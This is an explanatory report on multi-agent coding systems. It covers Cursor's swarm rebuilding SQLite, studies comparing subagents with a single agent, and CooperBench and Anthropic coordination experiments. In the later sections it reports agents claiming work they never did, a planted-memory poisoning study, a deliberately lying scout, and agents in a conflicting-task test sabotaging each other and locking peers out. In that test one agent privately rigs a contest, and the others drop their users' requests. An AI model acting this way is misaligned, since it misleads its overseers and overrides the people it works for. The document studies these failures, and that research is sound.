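By July 2026 Cursor had rebuilt the swarm around its own version control system. Lin says in *Agent swarms and the new model economics* that the system peaks at about 1,000 commits a second. Git makes users wait for one another during some operations, which is a problem for hundreds of agents but hardly matters to one developer. Anthropic also switched to its own version control system after its merges per day grew more than tenfold.

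Speed alone would not have stopped the agents from doing conflicting work. Sometimes two planners, unaware of each other, built the same component in different ways. Cursor now instructs planners to make design decisions themselves and never to let two parts of the tree decide the same question. In other cases, planners knew of each other and kept reversing each other's changes. Agents therefore record decisions in shared design documents, and code that relies on a decision includes a compiler-checked reference to the relevant document. If two documents conflict, another agent reconciles them, and the references show which code needs to be updated.

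When merging, workers tended to overwrite the other agent's change or abandon their own, so a neutral agent now settles each conflict. Many conflicts occurred in a few files that kept growing because many agents each added a little and nobody trimmed them. Workers can now flag such a file, and the system blocks commits to it until an agent splits it up.

The agents were also reluctant to change central code, which Lin attributes to their having learned from projects with humans in charge. Cursor now lets a worker deliberately break the rest of the program if the change is worthwhile and the worker leaves a comment explaining why. Other agents then find that their code no longer compiles, read the comment and adapt. This works only if the compiler catches the mismatch, so it would not help with the seconds and minutes in the earlier example, which most compilers treat simply as numbers.

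### Rebuilding SQLite

Cursor compared the old and new swarms by having each write a version of SQLite, a widely used database program, in the programming language Rust. The agents received SQLite's 835-page manual but no source code, tests or internet access. Cursor tried four combinations of models: GPT-5.5 as both planner and worker, Grok 4.5 as both, and either Claude Opus 4.8 or Claude Fable 5 as planner with Cursor's cheaper Composer 2.5 as worker. It then measured how many queries each database answered correctly in sqllogictest, a test suite from the SQLite project.

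| | Old swarm | New swarm |
|---|---|---|
| Score at four hours, all combinations | 11–77% | 73–85% |
| Merge conflicts, Grok 4.5 | Over 70,000 before Cursor paused the run | Under 1,000 in four hours |
| Conflicts in the worst file, Grok 4.5 | 7,771 | 47 |
| Packages of code, Grok 4.5 | 54, three of them for SQL | 9 |
| Final lines of code, Fable 5 and Composer 2.5 | 64,305 | 9,908 |
| Final lines of code, Opus 4.8 and Composer 2.5 | 19,013, scoring 97% | 4,645, scoring 100% |

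All four runs of the new swarm eventually scored 100%. With Grok 4.5, the old swarm made 68,000 commits in about two hours, roughly 70 times the new swarm's pace, and had more conflicts than commits. The new swarm must have made only about 1,000 in the same time, far fewer than its version control could handle. Avoiding unnecessary changes seems to have mattered more than processing them quickly.

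SQLite is an unusually favourable project for such a test. Its manual describes the intended behaviour in detail, and its test suite contains millions of queries with known answers. On most projects, nobody could tell so precisely whether the result was 73% or 100% correct. SQLite's source code is also public, so the models had presumably seen it in training. Cursor checked the agents' code for cheating and didn't tell them about the suite, so they had to work from the manual and any tests they wrote. The suite checks only the answers to queries, not speed or whether data survives a power cut.

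Costs varied far more than scores. The run with GPT-5.5 in both roles cost $10,565, while the one with Opus 4.8 as planner and Composer 2.5 as worker cost $1,339. Planning cost roughly $1,000 in both runs, so almost all the saving came from the workers, which cost $9,373 in the first run and $411 in the second. The choice of planner can also affect how much the workers cost. Fable 5 cost slightly less than Opus 4.8 for planning, but its workers used several times as many tokens, which made the whole run substantially more expensive.

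Cursor seems to have run each combination only once, and the prompts did not suit every model. Cursor wanted to include GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model went into runaway spirals and there was no time to adjust the prompts. The compiler project cost more than any of these runs, but it used an older model on a different program, so comparing costs can't establish which design is better. Carlini built the plan into the tests in advance, whereas Cursor's planners work it out as they go. Cursor's approach suits projects without a ready-made list of failures, but it makes every worker dependent on the planners' judgement.

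### How an early mistake spreads

The first version of Cursor's browser had an architecture that could not grow into a full browser. Lin blames the original instructions, which the agents followed faithfully. In a later run, agents with new instructions restructured the whole project and took a few days to get the code working again.

Shared notes can make a mistake hard to notice. Suppose a planner writes in a design document that the program stores dates in local time, although the customer needs UTC. Ten workers write code and tests that follow the document, and all the tests pass. A later agent that finds the same rule in the document, the code and the tests may mistake them for three independent confirmations, though all three come from the planner's one sentence.

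Experiments with simpler agents support parts of this account. *MemDoctor* (2026) planted false records in the memory of agents that answer questions about long dialogues. At the end of the dialogue, 80% of the false records were still in memory, and 97% of the wrong answers cited them. The false records raised the failure rate by 68 percentage points when the agent had no other evidence, but by only 10 when other records or images supported the right answer. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) describes how an agent writes an error back into memory when it follows a faulty rule and then derives new rules from the resulting work. In the model from *From Spark to Fire* (2026), agents that reuse each other's text can settle into a stable false consensus.

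Notes that every agent reads are both useful and risky. In Cursor's swarm, the agents write a folder called the Field Guide, and the harness loads its index into every new agent. Lin calls the early results promising but gives no measurements. A false line in that index would reach the whole swarm. Anthropic's "dreaming" feature for Managed Agents could remove some bad entries. According to The Decoder's *Claude's new "Dreaming" feature is designed to let AI agents learn*, it reads a memory store and up to 100 past sessions, removes duplicates and outdated entries, and writes a new version while keeping the original. Anthropic, quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026), says this reveals patterns that a single agent can't see, including recurring mistakes and "workflows that agents converge on". But if agents converged on a workflow because they had all read the same bad note, dreaming might treat that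 workflow as good practice.

Agents often have the evidence to catch an error but don't use it. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had Claude read the full records of 95 failed runs by six multi-agent systems. The original error typically entered about 18% of the way through. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the failure, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on the contradiction. Restoring the agents to an earlier state would have been enough in only 35 runs. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agents would have followed again. Most of these systems were answering research questions rather than writing software, and a study of failures can't show how often agents recover. The findings do suggest that saved sessions protect a project much better against crashes than against bad plans.

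Developers try to catch mistakes before agents build on them. Anthropic told its planner to leave out technical details, since an error there would carry through to later work. In February 2026, Cursor released a version of its harness to customers for runs that often last more than a day. *Expanding our long-running agents research preview* explains that a slightly wrong assumption can end in a completely wrong solution, so the harness proposes a plan and waits for the user's approval.

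Cursor's swarm uses several kinds of reviewer to catch errors that get through. Some see a worker's full transcript, some only its output and some only the codebase, and they may run on different models. Lin suspects that this contributed greatly to the quality of the SQLite runs, because reviewers with different information miss different things. A reviewer that doesn't see the worker's reasoning can't be influenced by it, but if the mistaken design document is in the repository, that reviewer will read it too and may approve code that follows it.

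## When subagents do better than a single agent

Cursor's SQLite runs compared one swarm with another, so they can't show whether a single agent would have done as well. A swarm could beat a single agent by finishing sooner, producing a better result, or producing the same result for less money. A run can easily finish sooner without being better or saving money.

### What a fair comparison holds equal

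Suppose one agent builds a small program in an hour. It plans for 5 minutes, spends 20 minutes on one module and 10 minutes on each of three others, then connects them in 5 minutes. If it instead gives each module to a subagent, which needs 2 extra minutes to read the plan, the subagents finish after 22, 12, 12 and 12 minutes. The main agent has to wait for the slowest one, so the job takes 5 + 22 + 5 = 32 minutes, still more than half the original time. Splitting one of the 10-minute modules would save no time, but splitting the 20-minute module evenly between two subagents would cut the total to 22 minutes.

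Whether the group or the single agent does better depends on whether they are compared at equal time or equal cost. The five agents work for a total of 68 minutes, which costs $6.80. After 32 minutes, the group has a finished program and the single agent is about halfway. But once each side has spent $6, the single agent has finished, while the group's slowest subagent is still writing and the group has no working program yet.

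Comparing at equal cost matters even more when the group does better than the single agent, because the group has usually spent more. A single agent might have used the same money to work longer or test more. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) cites Anthropic's estimate that token use alone explains 80% of the variation in the performance of its multi-agent research system. A comparison at equal cost shows whether dividing the work achieved anything that extra spending on a single agent would not have.

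### Sixty programs, built alone and with subagents

Lyu and colleagues had Codex build whole programs from scratch. They drew 30 tasks at random from each of two benchmarks, NL2Repo and ProgramBench, with ten at each of three difficulty levels. NL2Repo gives the agent only a written specification of a Python library. ProgramBench gives it documentation and a working copy of the program to rebuild, called the reference program, which the agent may run but not take apart. Both benchmarks hide their tests, so the agent has to judge when it is done.

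In some runs the agent worked alone. In others, an extra sentence in the prompt let it delegate to up to 20 subagents at once and decide how to do so. Each run ended when the agent declared the task complete, or after four hours. The researchers scored copies of the code saved every five minutes and calculated the cost of every model request, so they could find the score at any time or cost.

| Tasks and model | Tests passed, alone → with subagents | Minutes | Cost |
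|---|---|---|---|
| NL2Repo, GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.7% → 70.6% | 26.6 → 19.3 | $3.02 → $11.56 |
| ProgramBench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.2% → 77.4% | 39.3 → 40.2 | $5.69 → $18.32 |
| ProgramBench, GPT-6 Sol | 69.5% → 71.0% | 18.0 → 24.0 | $1.77 → $5.52 |
| ProgramBench, GPT-6.1 Sol | 79.5% → 84.2% | 60.8 → 52.4 | $5.50 → $14.30 |

Subagents raised the three models' average scores by 1.2 to 4.7 percentage points and multiplied the cost by 2.6 to 3.8. The costs use GPT-5.6 Sol's prices for all three models, so they in effect compare token use. More than half of the 4.7-point gain came from one program, hush, on which the single agent passed 13% of the tests and the group passed 88%. The model with the largest average gain had a median gain of 1.5 points.

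At equal elapsed time, the group was clearly ahead only on NL2Repo. After five minutes it passed 47.2% of the tests, against 16.9% for the single agent. NL2Repo tests each module separately, so modules that subagents write in parallel can start passing as soon as they are written. ProgramBench tests the whole program, so no test can pass until the file that connects the modules exists. The group typically wrote that file after 11.6 minutes, compared with 9.0 for the single agent.

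At equal cost, the single agent matched or beat the group. With GPT-5.6 Sol and a $3 budget, the single agent passed 67.1% of the tests on NL2Repo, compared with 31.5% for the group, and 67.6% on ProgramBench, compared with 0%. On ProgramBench, the group took the lead only after spending about $23, four times the cost of an average single-agent run.

Cheaper subagents didn't help either. When GPT-5.6 Sol delegated to the much cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna, the group scored about two points below the single agent on both benchmarks and still cost more. On NL2Repo, the Luna subagents accounted for only 3% of the cost. The main agent alone cost 1.6 times as much as a single agent, presumably because it had to write assignments, read reports and check the work. Cursor saved money by using cheap workers, but it compared them with expensive workers rather than with a single agent.

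The results behind these averages vary a lot by chance. Two runs of the same set-up on the same ProgramBench task differed by about 7 points on average, more than any of the gains in the table. On 10 of the 30 tasks, the subagents' gain changed sign when the researchers repeated the comparison. The gain on NL2Repo could plausibly be anything from −3.3 to +8.4 points. The evidence that subagents cost more is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they improve quality.

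### Stopping too early

With GPT-6.1 Sol, the median gain was 8.4 points on hard ProgramBench tasks and 1.0 on the others. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the two medians were nearly equal. Lyu and colleagues then ran 16 hard tasks, including the ten from the random sample, to find out where the gain came from. Working alone, a GPT-5.6 Sol agent passed 56.4% of the tests, and with subagents it passed 8.8 points more.

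Those subagents wrote almost none of the code. In one round of 30 runs on the random tasks, only 2 of 331 subagents contributed to the program. The rest mostly ran the reference program on various inputs and reported what it did. If the gain comes from these checks, a single agent should be able to get it by doing more of them.

Single agents checked too little. The researchers read 17 runs by hand, and every one ended right after a check passed. One agent rebuilt skeema, a database tool, without testing it on a working database. Agents rebuilding gittype, a typing tutor, printed error messages to the wrong output channel. Their checks merged the two output channels and so couldn't detect the mistake, which caused dozens of hidden tests to fail.

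To test this explanation, the researchers added a short instruction to the single agent's prompt: try every command and option of the reference program before writing any code, record the results, and check them all before finishing. GPT-5.6 Sol's average score rose by 6.7 points, most of the gain from subagents. The instruction raised the cost by 50%, while subagents raised it by 275%. On atlas, a database schema tool, the agent passed 47% of the tests with neither, 75% with the instruction and 77% with subagents. But a few such tasks dominate the average. The median gain was only 1.3 points from the instruction, compared with 4.9 from subagents.

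The instruction brought no improvement when the same model ran in a different harness, DeepSeek's dsh. On four hard NL2Repo tasks, which have no reference program, the researchers instead told the agent to check every example in the specification, and it scored lower on all four.

### Why the gain shrank with a newer model

Subagents helped GPT-6.1 Sol less than they helped GPT-5.6 Sol. Working alone on the 16 hard tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol continued for 67 minutes on average, compared with 32 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and passed 73.5% of the tests. Adding subagents raised its score by only 2.8 points, and the instruction to probe lowered it slightly. On atlas, the new model passed 88% alone, which left little room for improvement. Lyu and colleagues suggest that newer models already do the checking that older ones left to subagents.

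In the scores for individual tasks, early stopping seems to explain a few large gains very well but the smaller ones less well. On atlas, gittype, skeema and the file browser broot, the average gain from subagents fell from 21 points with GPT-5.6 Sol to 3 with GPT-6.1 Sol. On the other twelve tasks it fell from 4.7 to 2.8, but a single bad run explains that decline. In that run, one subagent's module made the network library quinn wait 30 seconds on every client call, and the group finished 28 points behind the single agent. On the eleven tasks left after excluding quinn, the average gain rose from 3.4 to 5.6 points. Most of these figures come from one run per task, so neither trend is firm.

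The number of checks, counted as commands that ran both programs on the same input, is also a poor guide to the score. The group's lead was largest with GPT-5.6 Sol, where the group ran 17 checks per task and the single agent ran 15. It was smallest with GPT-6.1 Sol, where the group ran 56 and the single agent ran 19. The coverage of the checks presumably matters more than their number.

### Starting again with an empty conversation

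To rule out early stopping as the cause of any gap, Lyu and colleagues chose three hard tasks and told the agents to continue whenever they stopped. Single agents ran for up to 20 hours and groups usually for 4. In the groups, the main agent was also told to use subagents aggressively and give each its own module. On delta, a program for viewing changes to files, the single agent led until each side had spent about $100, and then the group overtook it. At $260, the group passed 84.0% of the tests and the single agent passed 75.2%. On lightningcss, which shrinks style sheets for web pages, the two finished almost level. On solar, a compiler, the single agent did better.

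Every subagent starts with a fresh context, and the researchers gave a single agent the same advantage. They took code that a single agent had worked on for 8 to 12 hours and continued it in two ways. One agent resumed the old conversation, with the usual compaction. The other started with an empty conversation and cleared it every three hours, keeping only the files. The fresh agent was ahead over the first hour in all six comparisons, across three tasks and two models. In five of them, its lead was less than a point and the two runs finished with similar scores.

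The sixth comparison, with GPT-6.1 Sol on delta, shows how an agent can get stuck. The resumed agent, which kept its conversation, had notes listing one open item, syntax highlighting, and it spent 52 of its next 55 checks on that. It gained no tests in the first hour and almost none in the next eleven hours. Two fresh agents read the manual, tried many other features and gained 19 and 48 tests within an hour. On this task, clearing the conversation worked about as well as using a team of subagents. With about $153 spent in total, the two fresh chains had reached 91.7% and 89.3%, a team that had started from scratch 90.1%, and the resumed agent 82.5%.

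The resumed agent had an accurate note of what it was doing, and because of the note it kept working on a task that was no longer productive. This differs from the usual account of context rot, in which clutter hides useful information.

### Writing separate modules

A fresh context did not close the gap for GPT-5.6 Sol on delta. All the single agents, fresh or resumed, stayed 5.5 to 8.7 points behind the group at equal cost. The remaining difference Lyu and colleagues found was the code's structure. The single agent put all 7,728 lines in one file, while the group wrote 22 files with simpler functions. An agent that changes a small module has less code to read and less code it could break.

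The evidence for this mechanism is weaker, because the researchers observed the structure without changing it directly. In a partial test, they told a single agent to split the work into modules but gave it no subagents. After four hours it scored 57.6%, compared with 54.1% for an ordinary single agent and 67.9% for groups, so the instruction explains at most about a quarter of the lead. On lightningcss, the single agent also wrote one file and did as well as the group.

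Modules can also fail to work together. When a group of subagents built an interpreter for the programming language Lua, each subagent wrote one of the standard libraries. Two of the libraries needed information from the core about which functions were running, but no agent was responsible for providing it. That gap accounted for 69 of the 76 tests that only the single agent passed.

### Results from other tools and tests

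Lyu and colleagues repeated parts of the study in Claude Code with Opus 5.5, using ten tasks from each benchmark and one run per set-up. On ProgramBench, subagents raised the average score from 90.7% to 95.5% at 3.1 times the cost, and the gain again came from hard tasks. The group scored lower on NL2Repo because of a single task. In six pairs of shorter runs on delta and solar, the group was always ahead after two hours. With four hours, the single agent caught up on average, so for this model subagents often saved time rather than improving quality.

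Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a different coding benchmark. Teams of GPT 6 Sol or Opus 5.5 agents cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much as single agents. Only one of the four score differences was statistically significant, for GPT 6 Sol at medium reasoning effort. The extra money could instead pay for a single agent to reason for longer. *Do More Agents Help?* (2026) gave single agents and six multi-agent designs the same tools and counted their costs in the same way. Five of the six designs scored 2.6 to 11.3 points below the single agent, but the model was GPT-4.1, which is now old.

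Researchers agree less about which tasks benefit. Lyu and colleagues cite another team that built its own group of agents, ran it on all 200 ProgramBench tasks and found the largest gains on easy ones. How an orchestrator divides the work may therefore matter as much as the task's difficulty.

### Forty-five agents looking for vulnerabilities

When agents search for security flaws, a flaw that one agent misses does not spoil another's finding, whereas the parts of a program must fit together. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic asked 45 agents to find vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects. The agents had the same prompt, a virtual machine each and a shared forum. They reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided which were new and valid. With the model Claude Mythos Preview, this swarm found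 266 vulnerabilities, while independent agents, each assigned a section of code, found 21.

The two figures are not directly comparable because the swarm used 27 million tokens and the independent agents used 6.5 million. At their original rate, the independent agents would have found about 87 vulnerabilities with 27 million tokens, though they might well have run out of new ones first. Anthropic also confined the independent agents to each project's core directories, while the swarm could look anywhere and made roughly half its finds outside the core. If only finds in the core directories are counted, the swarm used about 200,000 tokens per vulnerability and the independent agents used about 310,000. Anthropic calls these rates comparable. The calculation is rough, since it also includes the tokens the swarm used outside the core.

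The published comparison can't separate the benefit of talking from the benefit of choosing where to look. A better test of coordination would let 45 agents search the same code with the same budget but no forum. The forum may have helped, since the swarm built its own tools and its agents specialised in particular kinds of flaw. The two methods found only 12 vulnerabilities in common, so the swarm missed 9 of the 21 that the independent agents found, despite spending four times as much. A security team that wants to find as many flaws as possible may do better to run both than to choose the more efficient one.

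### Folding subagents back into one agent

In October 2026, Anthropic advised companies to consider merging many of their subagents into the main agent. It had seen firms give each team its own subagent until the system looked like the company's organisation chart. When it compared the two approaches at several companies, a single agent often gave better answers than a group of specialists, and often did so faster and at lower cost. One customer found the single agent roughly twice as fast.

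Anthropic attributes this partly to details lost in handovers and partly to divided responsibility. Teams build overlapping subagents, add contradictory rules to a shared prompt and test only their own part. A single agent with every earlier result in its context can connect them. To keep that context from filling up, the agent is given short descriptions of its skills and tools and loads the full text of one only when needed. Newer models also need less structure around them.

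According to the summary in *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab* (Cornelißen, 2026), a company should first measure its system on about ten sample tasks with known good answers. It should then merge subagents one at a time, starting with those that wait for each other's results or use the same data. After each merge, it should run every task several times and check which results changed, since an average can hide a new failure. In one example, a merged customer-support agent became faster but began answering a question about a delivery date without looking up the date, which the shipping specialist had looked up.

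The advice comes more from customer-facing business systems than from coding. Cornelißen points out that it also promotes Anthropic's migration tools and names no customers. But the advice fits the coding results, in which a single agent achieved much of the subagents' gain when it checked more or started afresh.

Anthropic still recommends subagents when work can be done in parallel, when an agent's context gets too full, or when an agent has trouble choosing tools. It suggests dividing work by the context each part needs instead of by subject, which makes independent review a good task for a subagent. Subagents can also have different permissions, so one that reads untrusted web pages doesn't need to be able to change the code.

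The best case for using subagents is a hard project with clear internal boundaries, on which a single agent has stopped making progress. In one pair of long Claude Code runs that Lyu and colleagues did on delta, Opus 5.5 working alone stayed at 74.8% for almost five hours and ended at 78.4% after eight. With subagents, it reached 80.4% in two hours. The full four-hour run with subagents cost $217, and the single agent's eight hours cost $94. Many companies would pay the extra $123 to have the program six hours sooner.

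## How agents sharing a project fail to coordinate

Agents that build one program depend on each other's work, unlike agents that search for security flaws. A group can therefore fail at a job that any of its members could have done alone.

### Two features in one program

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of agents of equal rank that each add a feature to the same software. In one task, the software is an image library. One agent has to keep images editable after the user saves them, and the other has to add an automatic backup for when a save would overwrite a file. Both features affect the code that saves images. One programmer could easily write both, but two agents that each rewrite that code without considering the other's work may produce incompatible versions.

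The benchmark contains 652 such pairs of features, from 12 open-source libraries in four programming languages. The researchers wrote the tests by hand and built joint solutions to confirm that the features are compatible. The features are small, averaging 52 changed lines. Each agent sees only its own assignment and works in its own copy of the code, but it can message the other agent at any time. The researchers then merge the two patches (each agent's changes) and run the tests for both features, and the pair passes only if all the tests pass.

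In January 2026, a single GPT-5 agent that had to write both features passed 48% of the feature pairs, while two GPT-5 agents passed 28%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's pass rate dropped from 47% with one agent to 26% with two. In the version of the study presented in October, Khatua and colleagues also found that the best models failed about half of the pairs whose features the agents could each complete alone. Human developers working in pairs under the same constraints solved nine in ten tasks, while the agents solved three in ten, so dividing the work doesn't alone explain the agents' low scores.

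Larger teams did worse in a small test on 46 tasks, where success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some decline would be expected if each new agent added another feature that had to work. But if features passed independently at the rate the two-agent result implies, all three would pass 57% of the time and all four 47%, clearly more often than they did in the test.

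### Plans and promises

The agents in CooperBench spent up to 20% of their actions on messages. Messages reduced merge conflicts for most of the models, but didn't significantly raise the share of pairs that passed. Agents that sent a plan in their first turn ran into conflicts 29.4% of the time, compared with 51.5% for the others. But planning who edits which lines only prevents merge conflicts. In one failed run, two agents divided the lines correctly but never discussed which values their code should use.

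Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs to find out why they failed. In 42% of them, one agent had clearly announced its plans and the other carried on as if it hadn't. In one run, for example, an agent said where it would insert a set of global filters. Its partner had planned to use those filters but wrote its code as though they would not exist.

Broken promises caused another 32% of the failures. One agent promised to add a check at lines 100–104 and later reported that it had finished, but the merged code contained no such check. Its partner couldn't see that agent's copy of the code and had to rely on its message. The remaining 26% came from breakdowns in conversation, as when one agent asked which of two approaches the other preferred and never got an answer. These percentages rest on the researchers' reading of a small sample, and a single run can easily fail for more than one reason.

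Agents keep to agreements better when software enforces them. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Relic*, let groups of agents turn recurring problems into rules, such as a review before any change to a shared interface, and then gave the rules to new agents on a new project. Groups without the rules scored 25.4% on tests of the finished program's behaviour, and groups that could read the rules scored 34.6%. When the harness also applied the rules, for instance by assigning reviewers and checking for test results, the score rose to 41.2%.

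### Results since January

The performance gap between one agent and two has narrowed for some newer models. The benchmark's developers repeated the test with GPT-5.5 in May 2026, and CooperBench (2026) reports a gap of about 5 percentage points, compared with 20 for GPT-5. The newer agents ran in Codex and could exchange code through Git, so the model may not account for all of the improvement.

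| Model and date | One agent | Two equal agents | Two agents with more structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, January | 48% | 28% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, January | 47% | 26% | – |
| GPT-5.5, May | 56% | 51% | 61%, with a lead |
| Claude Opus 4.6, September (47 pairs) | 55% | 28% | 60%, with Relic |

With Claude Opus 4.6, two equal agents still passed only about half as many pairs as one agent working alone. Relic's rules removed that loss, but Relic passed only two more of the 47 pairs than the single agent did. Du and colleagues judged 183 of the benchmark's 652 pairs broken, and Relic passed 79.1% of the rest. If no agent could have passed the broken pairs, the scores on the full benchmark understate what both single agents and teams can do.

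With Git, the GPT-5.5 agents interfered with each other in new ways. Only 13% of their patches merged cleanly, 56% conflicted, and in 32% of cases both agents submitted the same patch. CooperBench attributes the identical patches to agents that kept downloading each other's changes until both had the code for one feature and had lost the other, but that can't be the whole explanation. When patches conflict, the evaluation uses only the first agent's patch. Since 51% of the pairs passed and only 13% merged cleanly, at least 38% must have passed with a single patch that contained both features, either because one agent wrote both or because it had added its partner's work.

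In the more successful GPT-5.5 teams, a lead agent wrote one feature, added the other agent's patch to its own work and tested the result. This added about two minutes to the lead's work, so the typical team needed 4 minutes 23 seconds, compared with 3 minutes 50 seconds for a single agent. In a smaller test, teams passed 31 of 50 pairs when they had a shared scratchpad for notes and 15 of 46 when they didn't.

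Working in turn avoids many of the conflicts, but it can introduce a different error. In CooperBench's *CooperAgents* (2026), a second agent started from the first agent's finished code and often broke the first feature without noticing. In a revised design, the first agent left a runnable test and the second had to keep it passing. On 14 closely connected pairs of features, the number completed rose from five to eight, and every extra pass came from a pair whose first feature had previously broken. On 14 pairs without this problem, the number fell from nine to eight. A design that split the first 14 pairs among agents working at the same time completed only two. These were single runs on small sets, but the test evidently helped with the error it was meant to catch.

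### Swarms building a game

Anthropic tested much larger groups in August 2026, asking swarms of 10 to 80 agents to build a text-based fantasy game for the web. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and each swarm shared a forum and a code repository for 12 hours. Some prompts only told the agents to form teams, some specified which teams to form, and some named one agent as CEO and told the rest to take assignments from it.

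All the games were bad, with confusing interfaces and a pace unsuited to human players. The choice of prompt made little difference. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a commentary on the experiments, argues that the CEO had a title but no real control. It couldn't cancel work or manage a budget, and there was no authoritative task list. Cursor's planners do have some control because they start the workers.

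The swarms differed more in how they combined their code. To add code to the game, an agent opened a pull request, a proposal to merge its changes into the main version. In the 80-agent swarms, Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents opened 876 pull requests and Opus 4.6 agents opened 980, but merged few of them. The pull requests often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. The share of pull requests merged fell steeply as these swarms grew.

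Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview merged most of their pull requests, but mainly because the agents stayed out of each other's files. Anthropic measured this with a code-sharing score, the proportion of the code in an agent's files that other agents wrote. An agent that works on a single file and writes 90 of its 100 lines scores 0.1. When an agent works on several files, the score gives more weight to files in which that agent wrote a larger share. The typical Opus 4.8 or Mythos Preview agent scored low. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with relatively high sharing.

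Newer models have largely stopped producing many abandoned changes, but not always because they have learned to work together. Working in separate files is often sensible, as long as someone makes sure that the parts fit. Since all the games were poor, the experiment can't show whether Sonnet 5's greater sharing produced better software.

### Copies that make the same choice

In an early version of the game experiment, 30 copies of one model started at the same time, and 18 of them created a Git branch (a separate line of changes) called mvp-game-loop. If several agents upload different work to a shared repository under one branch name, Git accepts the first upload and rejects the others until those agents rename their branches or combine their work. The agents chose the same name independently, because copies of a model with the same instructions and no history of their own tend to produce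 the same answer.

Copies of a model can clash over names, which is easy to fix, but they also tend to choose the same projects and strategies. When Anthropic asked a swarm to work together and have each agent create something impressive, over half of the agents built either a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself. The agents could talk to each other, but those on similar projects still ran into similar failures. In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

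Because copies make similar choices, it is risky to treat several of them as independent checks. Suppose each of five reviewers has a 20% chance of missing a certain bug. If their mistakes are independent, all five will miss it about once in 3,000 reviews, but if they are copies that overlook the same things, all five may miss it in one review out of five. Real copies presumably fall between these two cases, which is a reason to vary reviewers' information and models, as Cursor does.

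Copies can also exhaust a shared resource. Anthropic had agents manage job queues on a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. They all started background programs that tried to submit jobs 30 times per second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. Each agent's choice made some sense if the others held back, but they were all reasoning the same way. A shared forum might help agents agree on a limit, though Anthropic cautions that this depends on the agents' instructions and the model's tendency to cooperate.

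Anthropic doesn't compare models on these tests, so there is little reason to assume that newer models make more varied choices. A more capable model could be just as consistent, including in its mistakes. But Anthropic expects agents in real use to differ from each other more than those in its experiments, because they will have different histories and won't all be Claude models.

### Unreliable peers and private facts

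An agent in a group has to decide which reports to believe. Anthropic tested this by giving a listener agent 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, in a world it could not see. Four scripted scouts reported on conditions, and one lied at a fixed rate. Their reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report. Anthropic never told the listener that any scout might be unreliable.

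Newer models were better at recognising the contradictions. When the scout lied more often on the route task, Claude Mythos 5 still made the right decision about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%. Anthropic found that the models ranked in the same order across four scenarios. Software agents rarely face a deliberate liar, but a subagent that wrongly reports that a test passed creates a similar problem for its parent.

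A second experiment tested the opposite skill, changing the group's mind when one member knows something important. Anthropic borrowed the design, called a hidden profile, from research on human groups. Four agents discuss two options, such as two candidates for a job, and then vote. The facts all four know favour the wrong option, while only individual members know the decisive facts in favour of the right one. The group succeeds if someone mentions those facts and the others give them enough weight.

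Over 400 runs, groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups of other models did so only 17–36% of the time, which is worse than guessing between two options. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right, so these models could use the evidence, but group discussion led them to the option that the shared facts favoured.

Three agents on a software project might prefer a database because they have read the same favourable benchmark. A fourth has read the customer's contract, which requires data to stay in a country where that database is not available. If the fourth agent mentions this only in passing, or the others treat it as one objection among many, the group picks a database the customer can't use.

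Anthropic warns that making agents generally more sceptical isn't enough. A more sceptical agent would catch more lies but might also dismiss the one colleague with decisive evidence. Agents can avoid part of this trade-off by citing something the others can check, such as a line in the contract, so that nobody has to rely on the speaker's reputation.

### Three agents with incompatible tasks

In all these experiments except the queue, the agents had compatible tasks. Anthropic also tested agents whose tasks conflicted. It asked three copies of a model to rewrite the same Python backend, the server side of an application, one in Rust, one in Go and one in TypeScript. Each agent worked from its own virtual machine, and the backend ran on a fourth that all three could change. At first, none of them knew about the others.

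Every model tested soon assumed that the other agents were obstructing it on purpose and began to sabotage their work. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes per model and sorted them into four groups by outcome. An episode ended by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all agreed on a solution, while the remaining episodes never settled.

Hyrax's *When Agents Fight* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells checks for AI-written code, reports that 61% of runs with Sonnet 4.6 and 60% with Opus 4.6 ended by force. Other runs remained unsettled, and in some the agents gave up and refused to escalate. Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models usually reached some ending within two hours, and 98% of Mythos 5 runs ended in a truce.

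The 98% figure overstates how peaceful Mythos 5 was. Anthropic counted a run as a truce even if one agent locked the others out before restoring their access and making peace, as happened in some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5. Newer models were much better at ending the conflict but did not reliably avoid starting it. Anthropic concludes that more capable models are not necessarily better at coordinating and can take forceful action more quickly.

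A truce could also leave users without what they asked for. In the better cases, the agents explained that their instructions conflicted, removed their harmful code and asked a human to decide. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents instead held a contest to see which language produced the fastest application. One Rust agent proposed the contest while noting privately that Rust would probably win. The other two agents accepted the result and dropped their own users' requests, although the choice of language belonged to the people who had assigned the tasks.

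The experiment can't show how often such conflicts occur in real use. As *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* points out, the researchers deliberately assigned contradictory tasks and gave the agents full administrative control of the shared machine. All the agents were Claude models. Anthropic says that behaviour in real deployments inspired the test, but doesn't describe any particular case.

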